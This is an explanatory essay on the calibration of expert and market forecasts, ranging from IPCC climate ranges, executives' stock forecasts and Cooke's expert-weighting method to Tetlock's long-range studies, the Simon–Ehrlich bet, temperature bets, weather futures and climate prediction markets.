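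For its highest scenario, the IPCC's 2021 report gave a 90% range of 3.3 to 5.7°C above the pre-industrial level in 2081–2100. The 2013 report's range for a similar scenario was 3.2 to 5.4°C, after adding 0.61°C to convert it to the pre-industrial baseline. The limits changed little in eight years, but the IPCC's stated confidence in them rose from at least 66% to at least 90%.

The new method still needed judgement. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues had combined much of the same evidence in a formal calculation, which gave a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C for climate sensitivity. The IPCC chose a wider range. Nobody can check either range against the outcome yet, but psychologists and economists have tested how often experts' ranges contain the true value in subjects where the outcome is known sooner.

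### Executives' forecasts of the stock market

Between 2001 and 2011, Duke University asked American finance executives every quarter to forecast the S&P 500's return over the next year. Each gave a range that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, so well-calibrated ranges would contain the actual return 80% of the time. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analysed more than 13,300 of these forecasts in *Managerial Miscalibration* and found that the ranges contained the actual return only 36.3% of the time. Even in the calmest quarters, the figure was 59%.

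The 13,300 forecasts are much weaker evidence than they sound, because everyone who answered the same survey was predicting the same outcome, and ten years contain only ten separate yearly returns. The narrowness of the forecast ranges is stronger evidence. They averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of actual yearly returns spanned 42.2 points. Yearly returns have a standard deviation of about 17%, so even a perfectly centred 14.5-point range would contain only about a third of them.

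*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data and followed individual executives over time. The executives forecast an average return of 5.0%, which matched the average outcome, but their ranges were far too narrow. In the surveys after mid-2011, the outcome fell within those ranges even less often, 24.0% of the time.

These executives saw their mistakes within a year but learned little from them. After a miss, an executive typically widened the next range by about two percentage points, when it needed to be about 25 points wider. The first miss had the largest effect, and executives did not detectably widen their ranges after the ninth. Those whose early ranges were narrowest adjusted least, because people who are very sure of a belief treat a surprise as bad luck.

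To be well calibrated, the executives would have had to make their ranges almost three times as wide. The IPCC widened its ranges by a factor of 1.7 in 2013. This doesn't show that the IPCC did too little, because it started from models and the executives mostly from their own impressions. Only 5% to 8% of the executives invited answered the survey, and forecasting the market isn't their job. Ben-David and colleagues found that the executives were less overconfident in their ten-year forecasts than in their one-year forecasts, so a longer horizon doesn't always make overconfidence worse.

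### When experience produces good judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions are often wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often right. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn them through long practice with rapid and clear feedback.

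A nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit meets both conditions, because infections in newborns produce early signs and the nurse learns within a day or two whether a suspicion was right. A forecaster of individual stocks does not meet the first condition, because share prices already reflect most public information. Kahneman and Klein describe stock-picking as, to a good approximation, a "zero-validity" environment.

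| Forecast | Regular environment | Prompt feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's rain | yes | yes |
| A share's return above the index | barely | yes, but mostly noise |
| Global temperature in 2100, given emissions | yes | no |
| Whether one species survives to 2100 | partly | no |

Some fund managers seem to have skill before fees, so "zero" is a slight exaggeration. But even a good manager gets the direction right only 51.6% of the time, and someone who only counted right and wrong calls would need about 3,900 independent calls to tell that rate from a coin toss. A person can't learn such a weak pattern from experience, though a computer can find it and apply it consistently. Kahneman and Klein note that simple formulas outperform people in these conditions, largely because the formulas are consistent.

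Climate scientists have the opposite problem to stock-pickers: the system they study is regular, but they get almost no feedback about the distant future. The lack of feedback matters less when they calculate instead of relying on intuition, and most of a projection is calculation. But they have no equation for deciding whether to put 90% or 66% confidence in a model's 90% range, and none of them has ever seen how an earlier decision of this kind turned out.

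Experts' skill at one task can make it harder to notice that their judgement is less reliable on a related one. Weather forecasters are better at predicting ordinary temperature and rain than hail. A financial analyst may judge a company's prospects well and still be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise". A climate scientist who is excellent at finding faults in a cloud formula isn't necessarily good at estimating the probability of faults nobody has found.

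An expert's confidence in a judgement is no guide to its accuracy. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

### Asking climate scientists for probabilities

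In a 1995 expert elicitation study, Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists and asked each for a probability distribution for climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. Fifteen gave broadly similar answers with wide ranges. The sixteenth was nearly certain that the warming would be well under 1°C. That answer is almost certainly wrong, because the world has already warmed by more than that with carbon dioxide only about 50% above its pre-industrial level.

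Morgan and Keith also asked how uncertainty would change after 15 years of well-funded research. The scientists typically put the chance that it would grow substantially at about one in five. This was reasonable, because the IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity was 1.5 to 4.5°C in both 1990 and 2013. In 2010, Morgan, Keith and others interviewed 14 scientists, ten of whom put the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C at more than 17%. The IPCC's 2021 assessment implies a lower chance, because the top of its 66% range was 4°C.

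A government that wants a single answer from 16 scientists has to combine their probabilities. A simple average of the 1995 answers would have put the chance of very low climate sensitivity at about 6% because of one scientist. Keith argued in 1996 that analysts should rarely combine the judgements of experts who disagree about how the system works, and should instead show what follows if each expert is right. That approach is honest about the disagreement, but an engineer who must choose one height for a sea wall still has to weight the different views.

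### Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed setting those weights by testing the experts. Alongside the real question, each expert answers test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For every question, the expert gives three numbers that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in them, from lowest to highest.

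The calibration score starts from the mismatch between those shares and the actual ones:

mismatch = sum over the four intervals of observed share × ln(observed share ÷ expected share)

Suppose there are ten test questions, and the numbers of true answers that fall in Expert A's four intervals are 1, 4, 4 and 1. The mismatch is 2 × (0.1 × ln 2 + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45)), or 0.044. Multiplying by twice the number of questions gives 0.89, which corresponds to a score of 0.83 in a standard chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through luck.

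The information score rewards narrow ranges. It compares the expert's intervals with an even spread over all the values considered possible:

information = sum over the four intervals of stated probability × ln(stated probability ÷ interval's share of the possible values)

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but an expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off, such as 0.05, gets no weight. In this hypothetical example, three experts estimate how many centimetres melting ice will add to sea level, with possible values from 0 to 200. Each expert's ranges are as narrow on the test questions as on the real one.

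| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% points (cm) | 20, 60, 120 | 60, 80, 100 | 130, 135, 140 |
| True test answers in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.41 | 1.15 | 2.38 |
| Product | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| Final weight | 74% | 26% | none |

With equal weights, the chance of more than 120 centimetres would be about 35%, nearly all of it from Expert C, compared with about 5% with Cooke's weights. Expert C's ranges were by far the narrowest, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them. Narrow ranges can't make up for such poor calibration, because calibration scores differ by factors of hundreds, while information scores, which reward narrow ranges, differ only by factors of a few.

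In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke checked the method on 33 studies. They set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions, then scored the combined forecast on the rest by multiplying calibration by information. They repeated this for every possible split. The weighted forecasts beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage in 2008, when he held out one question at a time in a smaller set of studies.

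The weighted forecasts did better only because their ranges were narrower. On the held-out questions, they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted forecasts but somewhat less well calibrated. Someone worried mainly about overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

These tests can show only that experts who do well on some test questions do well on others. Forecasting 2100 may require different knowledge. Test questions need known answers, so they usually concern recent measurements, but sea level in 2100 depends on whether ice cliffs and glaciers behave in ways nobody has yet measured. The confident outlier of 1995 might well have answered questions about observed clouds and rainfall as accurately as the other fifteen experts.

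Jonathan Bamber and colleagues applied Cooke's method to the ice sheets in 2019, with 22 experts from Europe and North America. For warming of 5°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100, the experts' combined median estimate was 51 centimetres of sea-level rise from ice sheets alone, with a one-in-20 chance of more than 178 centimetres. After adding ocean warming and the melting of smaller glaciers, the team gave a 66% range of 79 to 174 centimetres for the total rise.

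In 2013 the IPCC gave a likely range of 52 to 98 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 for its highest scenario. It judged that only a collapse of Antarctic ice resting below sea level could push the rise substantially higher, and then by no more than several tenths of a metre. Bamber's figures differ mostly at the upper end, because the experts took seriously kinds of collapse that the models of the time represented poorly or not at all. No one can yet say whether the IPCC or Bamber's experts were better calibrated. Bamber's figures do correct for one known bias, since experts who were overconfident on the test questions received little weight.

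### Forecasts over 5 to 25 years

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on a few famous successes or failures. A proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce results, and few researchers have begun one.

From 1984 to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts. He published the results in 2005. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, the forecasters were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple rules that extended the current trend. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* adds that the experts fell into two overlapping groups, one that did worse than chance and one that beat chance and sometimes the simple rules.

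Kahneman and Klein concluded from this study that long-term political forecasting is impossible. That goes beyond the evidence, because the main results covered forecasts of no more than five years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues say in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) that the 2005 study had no data on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile.

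They then scored some longer forecasts that Tetlock had collected on the side. A total of 47 forecasters, in 1988 and 1997, estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 34 who took part in 1997 did the same for changes to national borders. The score was the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which was one if the event happened and zero if not. The skill figures below compare this score with the one a forecaster would get by always giving the rate at which such events turned out to occur. This benchmark is demanding because nobody could have known that rate in advance.

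| | Skill of specialists | Skill of other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Borders and secession | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Both groups had skill on both subjects, but only the specialists in nuclear weapons benefited from their expertise. As forecasts extended further ahead, errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Every group was well calibrated, with stated probabilities typically within about five percentage points of actual frequencies. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators on the study, singles out the nuclear specialists' advantage in 25-year forecasts as the surprise.

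The specialists' advantage took 25 years to measure, but it rests on so few events that a different decision by one government could have changed it. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and the first two tested weapons within weeks of each other in 1998. Only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear specialists. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also built a bomb, the specialists' lead grew. When they rescored them as if a nuclear war had broken out, the lead disappeared.

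The study also depended on choosing slow-moving subjects. Tetlock and colleagues compare them with houses on a steep hillside, where an engineer can say how quickly the risk adds up but not when a house will slide. A 10% chance of collapse in each five-year period adds up to 41% over 25 years, but people tend to give nearly the same answer for five years as for 25. Ecologists who ask colleagues for the chance that a species will die out, or glaciologists who ask about an ice shelf, face the same problem.

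### The 2022 tournament

A newer experiment may eventually provide better evidence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked 169 people for forecasts about threats to humanity, some for the next few years and some for 2100. Some of the participants were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts.

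By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that the typical individual in either group did not beat a forecast that assumed no change or one that extended the past trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it still did not beat the trend forecast.

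The climate questions that have come due concern technology. Both groups expected much faster progress than occurred.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Specialists' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity ($ per kg) | 4.50 | 3.50 | 7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air (million tonnes a year) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The specialists were less accurate on both questions. Their forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, which matters for climate projections because many low-emission scenarios depend on removing carbon dioxide from the air. But two questions are too few to show that climate specialists are generally too optimistic about technology, and forecasters in the same tournament underestimated progress in artificial intelligence.

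In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the correlations between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried than the others, so short-run accuracy has not so far shown whose views about 2100 to believe, as the institute had hoped it would. With 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events that did not happen, the analysis could have missed a modest relationship. The tournament's first test on the climate itself will be a question about global temperature that resolves in 2030.

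### Alarm or restraint

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists' habits of caution lead them to err "on the side of least drama", rather than to exaggerate as critics often claim. An assessment that hundreds of people must agree on tends to leave out whatever they can't yet calculate.

Sea level is the best evidence that experts' forecasts have been too restrained. The IPCC's 2007 projections left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because models couldn't yet represent it, and the sea has mostly risen faster than the IPCC's central projections. Arctic ice also shrank faster than models projected. In 2013 the IPCC lowered its range for warming in 2016–2035, and warming is now at or above the top of that range.

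Experts have also erred towards alarm. In 1990 the IPCC projected faster warming than occurred. In 2007 it said that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035. That claim had no scientific basis, and the IPCC admitted in 2010 that it was wrong. For years many researchers presented the highest emission scenario as what would happen without climate policy. Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in 2020 that this scenario had become increasingly implausible. The highest scenario in the current round leads to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.4°C for the highest in the IPCC's 2021 report.

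Among the old global temperature projections that Hausfather and colleagues scored, those that missed were split almost evenly between predicting warming that was too fast and too slow. This counts against the idea that climate scientists exaggerate warming to attract attention or money. Tetlock and colleagues tested a similar suspicion that nuclear specialists would exaggerate the danger that made their work important. All the forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but the specialists did so less than the rest.

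The direction of error therefore depends on the subject, and a reader who adjusted every climate forecast downwards to correct for alarmism, or upwards to correct for caution, would make some of them worse. The case for adjusting is strongest for sea level, because the likely range leaves out larger rises that engineers need to consider when designing coastal defences, such as a flood barrier for London. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions, but said that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out.

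## Bets and market prices as tests of climate forecasts

An expert who tells an interviewer how much the sea will rise by 2100 loses nothing if the figure is wrong. People who bet on a forecast can lose money, and they have to agree beforehand on a measurement, a date and the odds.

### Simon and Ehrlich's five metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected a growing population to use up the Earth's resources and drive up their prices. The economist Julian Simon expected people to find new supplies and substitutes. He let Ehrlich choose the materials for a bet. In 1980 Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in September 1990, after allowing for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less.

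The real price of the five together fell by 36%, as Pooley and Tupy report in *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re‐examined* (2020), and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576. (That is more than 36% of $1,000 because they settled in 1990 dollars.)

Simon was fairly lucky with the starting year. Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010) reports that he would have won ten-year bets begun in eight years of the 1980s but only four of the 1990s. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) tested every starting year since 1900. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) examined each metal separately, decade by decade.

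| Analysis | Bets compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 99 ten-year periods, 1900–2008 | Ehrlich wins 62% |
| Kiel and colleagues | 84 twenty-five-year periods, 1900–2008 | Ehrlich wins 60% |
| Pooley and Tupy | 1900–2019, leaving out war years | Simon wins 70% |
| Our World in Data | each metal, each decade since 1900 | about even |

The 99 periods overlap so much that they contain only about ten separate decades. If each decade were a coin toss, Ehrlich's share of wins would typically differ from 50% by 16 percentage points, so winning 62% of the periods doesn't show that the odds favoured him.

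How far one bet should change anyone's mind depends on how much likelier the result was under one view than under the other:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if Simon is right ÷ chance if Ehrlich is right)

Suppose metal prices vary so much that Simon would win 60% of ten-year bets if he was right about scarcity, and 40% if Ehrlich was right. Someone who began undecided should be 60% confident in Simon after he wins one bet. Reaching 95% confidence would take eight wins in a row, or eighty years.

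The long price record is better evidence than the bet. According to Our World in Data, real prices of the five metals are not much different from those in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. This favours Simon's view for these metals, but it is not evidence about resources that have no market price, such as a stable climate.

### Bets on global temperature

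In 2005 the climate scientist James Annan bet two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, $10,000 that 2012–2017 would be warmer than 1998–2003 in the US government's temperature record. According to *Climate bets* (2018), temperatures averaged 0.30°C above the 1971–2000 level in the earlier period and 0.55°C above it in the later one, so Annan won by 0.25°C.

Luck played a much smaller part in this result than in Simon's. The midpoints of the two periods are 14 years apart, so warming of 0.2°C a decade would make the second period 0.28°C warmer. If yearly temperatures scatter independently by 0.1°C, as assumed earlier, chance typically shifts the difference between two six-year averages by only 0.06°C. Annan was almost certain to win if the world kept warming at 0.2°C a decade, and almost certain to lose if it cooled at that rate. Because Annan would also have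 had about a 99% chance of winning if the world had warmed by just 0.1°C a decade, the bet was a good test of whether the world would cool but useless for choosing between climate models.

Scott Armstrong, who had argued for a no-change benchmark, challenged the former US vice-president Al Gore to a ten-year bet in 2007. Gore declined, but Armstrong kept score from 2008 to 2017, using satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere. Armstrong's *A Friendly Bet on Global Warming* explains that warming of 3°C a century stood in for Gore's forecast. Each month counted for whichever forecast was closer. Fox News' *Al Gore would have lost global warming bet, academic says* reports that "no change" won more months over the decade, though it lost in the final two years.

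Moyhu (2018), a blog on climate data, objects that the IPCC's projection was about 0.2°C a decade, not 0.3°C, and was for surface temperatures. Armstrong counted a month for "no change" if the temperature had risen by less than half of what the rival forecast implied, a threshold that rises by 0.15°C a decade. After ten years, warming of 0.2°C a decade would put the temperature only 0.05°C above that threshold. If the starting year happened to be 0.05°C warmer than the underlying trend, the trend would stay below the threshold for the whole decade. Armstrong could therefore have won most months even if the IPCC's actual projection had been exactly right.

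Gavin Schmidt (2021) points out in *Don't climate bet against the house* that the satellite trend from 2007 to 2020 was above 0.3°C a decade, while Armstrong's count still had "no change" narrowly ahead.

The third test began in 2008, when Noel Keenlyside and colleagues forecast that natural changes in the oceans might stop global temperature from rising over the next decade. Climate scientists at the blog RealClimate offered to bet against the forecast, but Keenlyside's team ignored the offer. When the forecast period ended, RealClimate's *And the winner is…* (2015) reported that temperatures had been running more than 0.15°C above the forecast.

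Keenlyside's team had started their model from observed ocean conditions to improve its forecasts. Runs of the same model without that step, driven only by the forcing, were much closer to what happened. That comparison is more useful than the lost bet because it suggests the starting procedure was at fault. RealClimate had warned of this in 2008, and two hindcasts in the original paper had also shown no skill. Long-term projections don't use that starting procedure, so the failure is little evidence against them.

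All these bets needed a willing opponent, which limits what the winners' record can show. E&E News' *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost* reports that seven prominent sceptics refused to bet with Annan. One of them, the physicist Richard Lindzen, would bet on cooling only at odds so long that Schmidt argues they put him well inside the mainstream. (A bettor who gets 50-to-1 odds on cooling can expect a profit while thinking it only about 2% likely.) Bettors have also beaten people who expected too much change. William Connolley won several bets that Arctic summer sea ice would not collapse as soon as others predicted, mostly by extending its existing trend. A straight line would have won most of these bets too, so they do not show that climate models predict better than a straight line.

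Some winners also never got their money. By early 2021 the two physicists had not paid Annan and had not answered emails for two years. Schmidt notes that if people will make bets they don't intend to honour, betting no longer reveals who believes what they say.

### What weather futures show

Traders on an exchange put up money in advance, so the loser can't simply refuse to pay. Since 2001 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange has offered contracts on monthly temperatures in American cities. Energy companies use them to protect themselves against risks such as a mild winter, when customers buy little heating fuel.

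A summer contract counts cooling degree days:

cooling degree days = sum over the month of (day's average temperature − 65°F), counting cooler days as zero

Summer contracts count cooling degree days, which measure how far temperatures rise above 65°F, so a July with every day at 75°F has 310. Winter contracts count heating degree days, which measure how far temperatures fall below 65°F. Each degree day is worth $20, so a trader who buys at 310 makes $400 if the month ends at 330. Someone who expects 310 will buy below that and sell above it, so the price should settle near what traders expect on average, apart from any extra that companies pay for protection.

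Schlenker and Taylor (2021), in *Market expectations of a warming climate*, used these prices for eight cities from 2001 to 2020. Prices respond to weather forecasts up to about two weeks ahead, so to measure what traders expected of the climate rather than of the coming weather, they averaged the prices from the fourth week before each month began. They then fitted a yearly trend, allowing each city and month its own usual level.

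| | Yearly change in prices | Yearly change at weather stations |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling degree days in a summer month | +2.4 | +3 |
| Heating degree days in a winter month | −1 | −2 |

Divided by the number of days in a month, the summer trend in prices is equivalent to about 0.44°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.55°C at the stations. The two trends don't differ significantly, because real weather is so noisy. The prices also rose at about the same rate as the average of 21 climate models, whose projections began in 2006.

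Trading was thin, so on many days the recorded price was the last one carried forward. Dropping contracts whose price had not moved that week removed about half the data but gave similar trends.

Schlenker and Taylor also argue that traders follow climate models rather than recent weather. Across cities and months, price trends resembled the trends in the models more than those recorded at weather stations. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a twenty-year trend at one airport contains a lot of random weather, while averaging 21 models removes most of it. The models would therefore tend to match prices better even if traders had never looked at them.

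February in the north-east is harder to interpret. Traders came to expect colder Februaries in the region, but neither the models nor the weather stations showed this trend. Schlenker and Taylor think the traders had read new research on the polar vortex, the cold air that circles the Arctic. They may have, but the price trend could also have been a mistake, since the weather did not match it.

The study shows that people with money at stake priced in a warming climate, but not that they expected the warming to continue. A trader who set each year's price at the average of the previous ten summers would produce the same upward trend, a few years late. Traders can price next July's temperature without any view about the climate in 2050. If they rely on climate models, as Schlenker and Taylor believe, their agreement with the models is not an independent check on the models.

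### Why a contract for 2100 would say little

Suppose an exchange sold a contract that paid $1 in 2100 if warming had passed 3°C. If the chance was p and safe investments returned r a year, a buyer should pay

price = p ÷ (1 + r)^years

If money can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract with a 50% chance of paying $1 in 74 years is worth 2.7 cents today. Raising the chance to 60% adds only about half a cent, and trading costs could easily exceed that.

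The exchange could pay interest on the money tied up, so that a 50% chance of winning $1 would cost 50 cents. But traders who knew better than the market would still earn very little per year for correcting a long-run forecast. If the price is 50 cents and the true chance is 60%, their expected gain is 20% on top of the interest, however long the contract takes to settle.

| Contract settles after | Expected gain a year, on top of interest |
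|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% |
| 10 years | 1.8% |
| 24 years (2050) | 0.8% |
| 74 years (2100) | 0.2% |

Most investors could expect a higher return from an index fund than from a contract that pays out on a long-run climate forecast. A trader could sell the contract early if its price rose, but would then be betting on other traders' opinions.

The exchange also has to stay in business until the contract pays out. If it has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has a 79% chance of lasting until 2050 and a 48% chance of lasting until 2100. Even a contract on something certain to happen would sell for well under its face value, and nobody could tell from the price whether traders doubted the warming or the exchange. Private bets are worse. Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* points out that the bettors may not live to pay or collect. Simon died in 1998 and Ehrlich in March 2026.

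### Longer-dated markets so far

ForecastEx, an exchange owned by the broker Interactive Brokers, does pay interest, at a rate of 3.83% according to *Climate Change and the Potential Benefit of Prediction Markets* (Torres, 2025). At the time, a contract paying $1 if 2035 was more than 1.59°C above the twentieth-century average cost 3 cents. Torres, who works for the broker, thought this price contradicted the IPCC, which gave better-than-even odds of passing 1.5°C by 2040. But the IPCC measures warming from the pre-industrial level, which was roughly 0.2°C cooler, so the contract required nearly 1.8°C of warming in one particular year. The price was also only 1 cent above the 2-cent minimum for contracts.

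In April 2025 the exchange added contracts on when a single year would first pass 2°C. Patrick Brown, the broker's head of climate analytics, published suggested odds in *How Quickly Will The Globe Warm?* (Brown, 2025). The odds came from climate models run under three emission scenarios, weighted 20%, 60% and 20%. For 2°C by 2045, the three scenarios gave 26%, 72% and 100%, a weighted average of 68%.

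*What do prediction markets indicate about the rhetoric* (Brown, 2025) reports a market price of 61% that November and calls it roughly in line with the original odds. So this price isn't an independent check on the models either. By August 2026 the price had fallen to 54%, and the price for passing 2°C by 2040 was 36%, according to *Fair Value Weather & Climate* (Brown, 2026). It is strange for the price to fall as a very strong El Niño develops. The 36% also looks low beside Hausfather's estimate that the twenty-year average will reach 2°C between 2043 and 2047, since a single hot year should get there first. Perhaps traders expected faster emission cuts, or perhaps too few people were trading for the price to mean much.

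Exchanges disagreed even on short-dated contracts. In the same month, the chance that 2026 would be the warmest year on record was 36% on ForecastEx, 65% on Kalshi and 70% on Polymarket. The exchanges use different temperature records, but Brown calculated chances of 48% and 53% for two of the main ones, so the choice of record explains only a small part of the gap. Traders put far less money into long-dated contracts. Kalshi's undated listing *Climate change* shows $5,620 traded on whether warming would pass 2°C before 2050, and $175,466 on whether one January would be the hottest ever.

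A price for 2045 temperatures also depends on both how much people will emit and how strongly the climate will respond. *Joint-outcome prediction markets for climate risks* (Roulston and Kaivanto, 2024) proposes separating the two by having traders bet on combinations of carbon dioxide level and temperature. If bets on all the outcomes with carbon dioxide between 450 and 460 parts per million cost 20 cents in total, and the ones that also have more than 2°C of warming cost 8 cents of that, the prices imply a 40% chance of passing 2°C at that level of carbon dioxide, which is the kind of conditional forecast that climate modellers make.

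With thousands of possible combinations of temperature and rainfall, most contracts would have no buyer or seller. The proposed solution is a computer program that always quotes a price, with a sponsor covering its losses in return for the information. A 2018 test used British temperature and rainfall for six separate months, with 5,207 combinations for each month. Twenty-eight university teams traded for prizes of up to £10,000. The prices converged on the right values, but the teams did most of their trading during the month they were forecasting, when weather forecasts and early measurements were already available.

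Roulston and Kaivanto (2024), in *Can expert prediction markets forecast climate-related risks?*, examined 24 expert prediction markets, including some on hurricanes and wheat yields, with horizons of 2 to 12 months. The markets' probabilities were consistent with good calibration, though 24 results are too few to reveal anything but severe overconfidence. In *A market mechanism for synthesizing predictions of physical climate risks* (Roulston and Kaivanto, 2026), they report horizons of up to 18 months and plans for longer ones. For markets lasting decades, they think the sponsor's money would have to be held in a separate interest-earning fund, run by an institution that traders expected to outlast the forecast.
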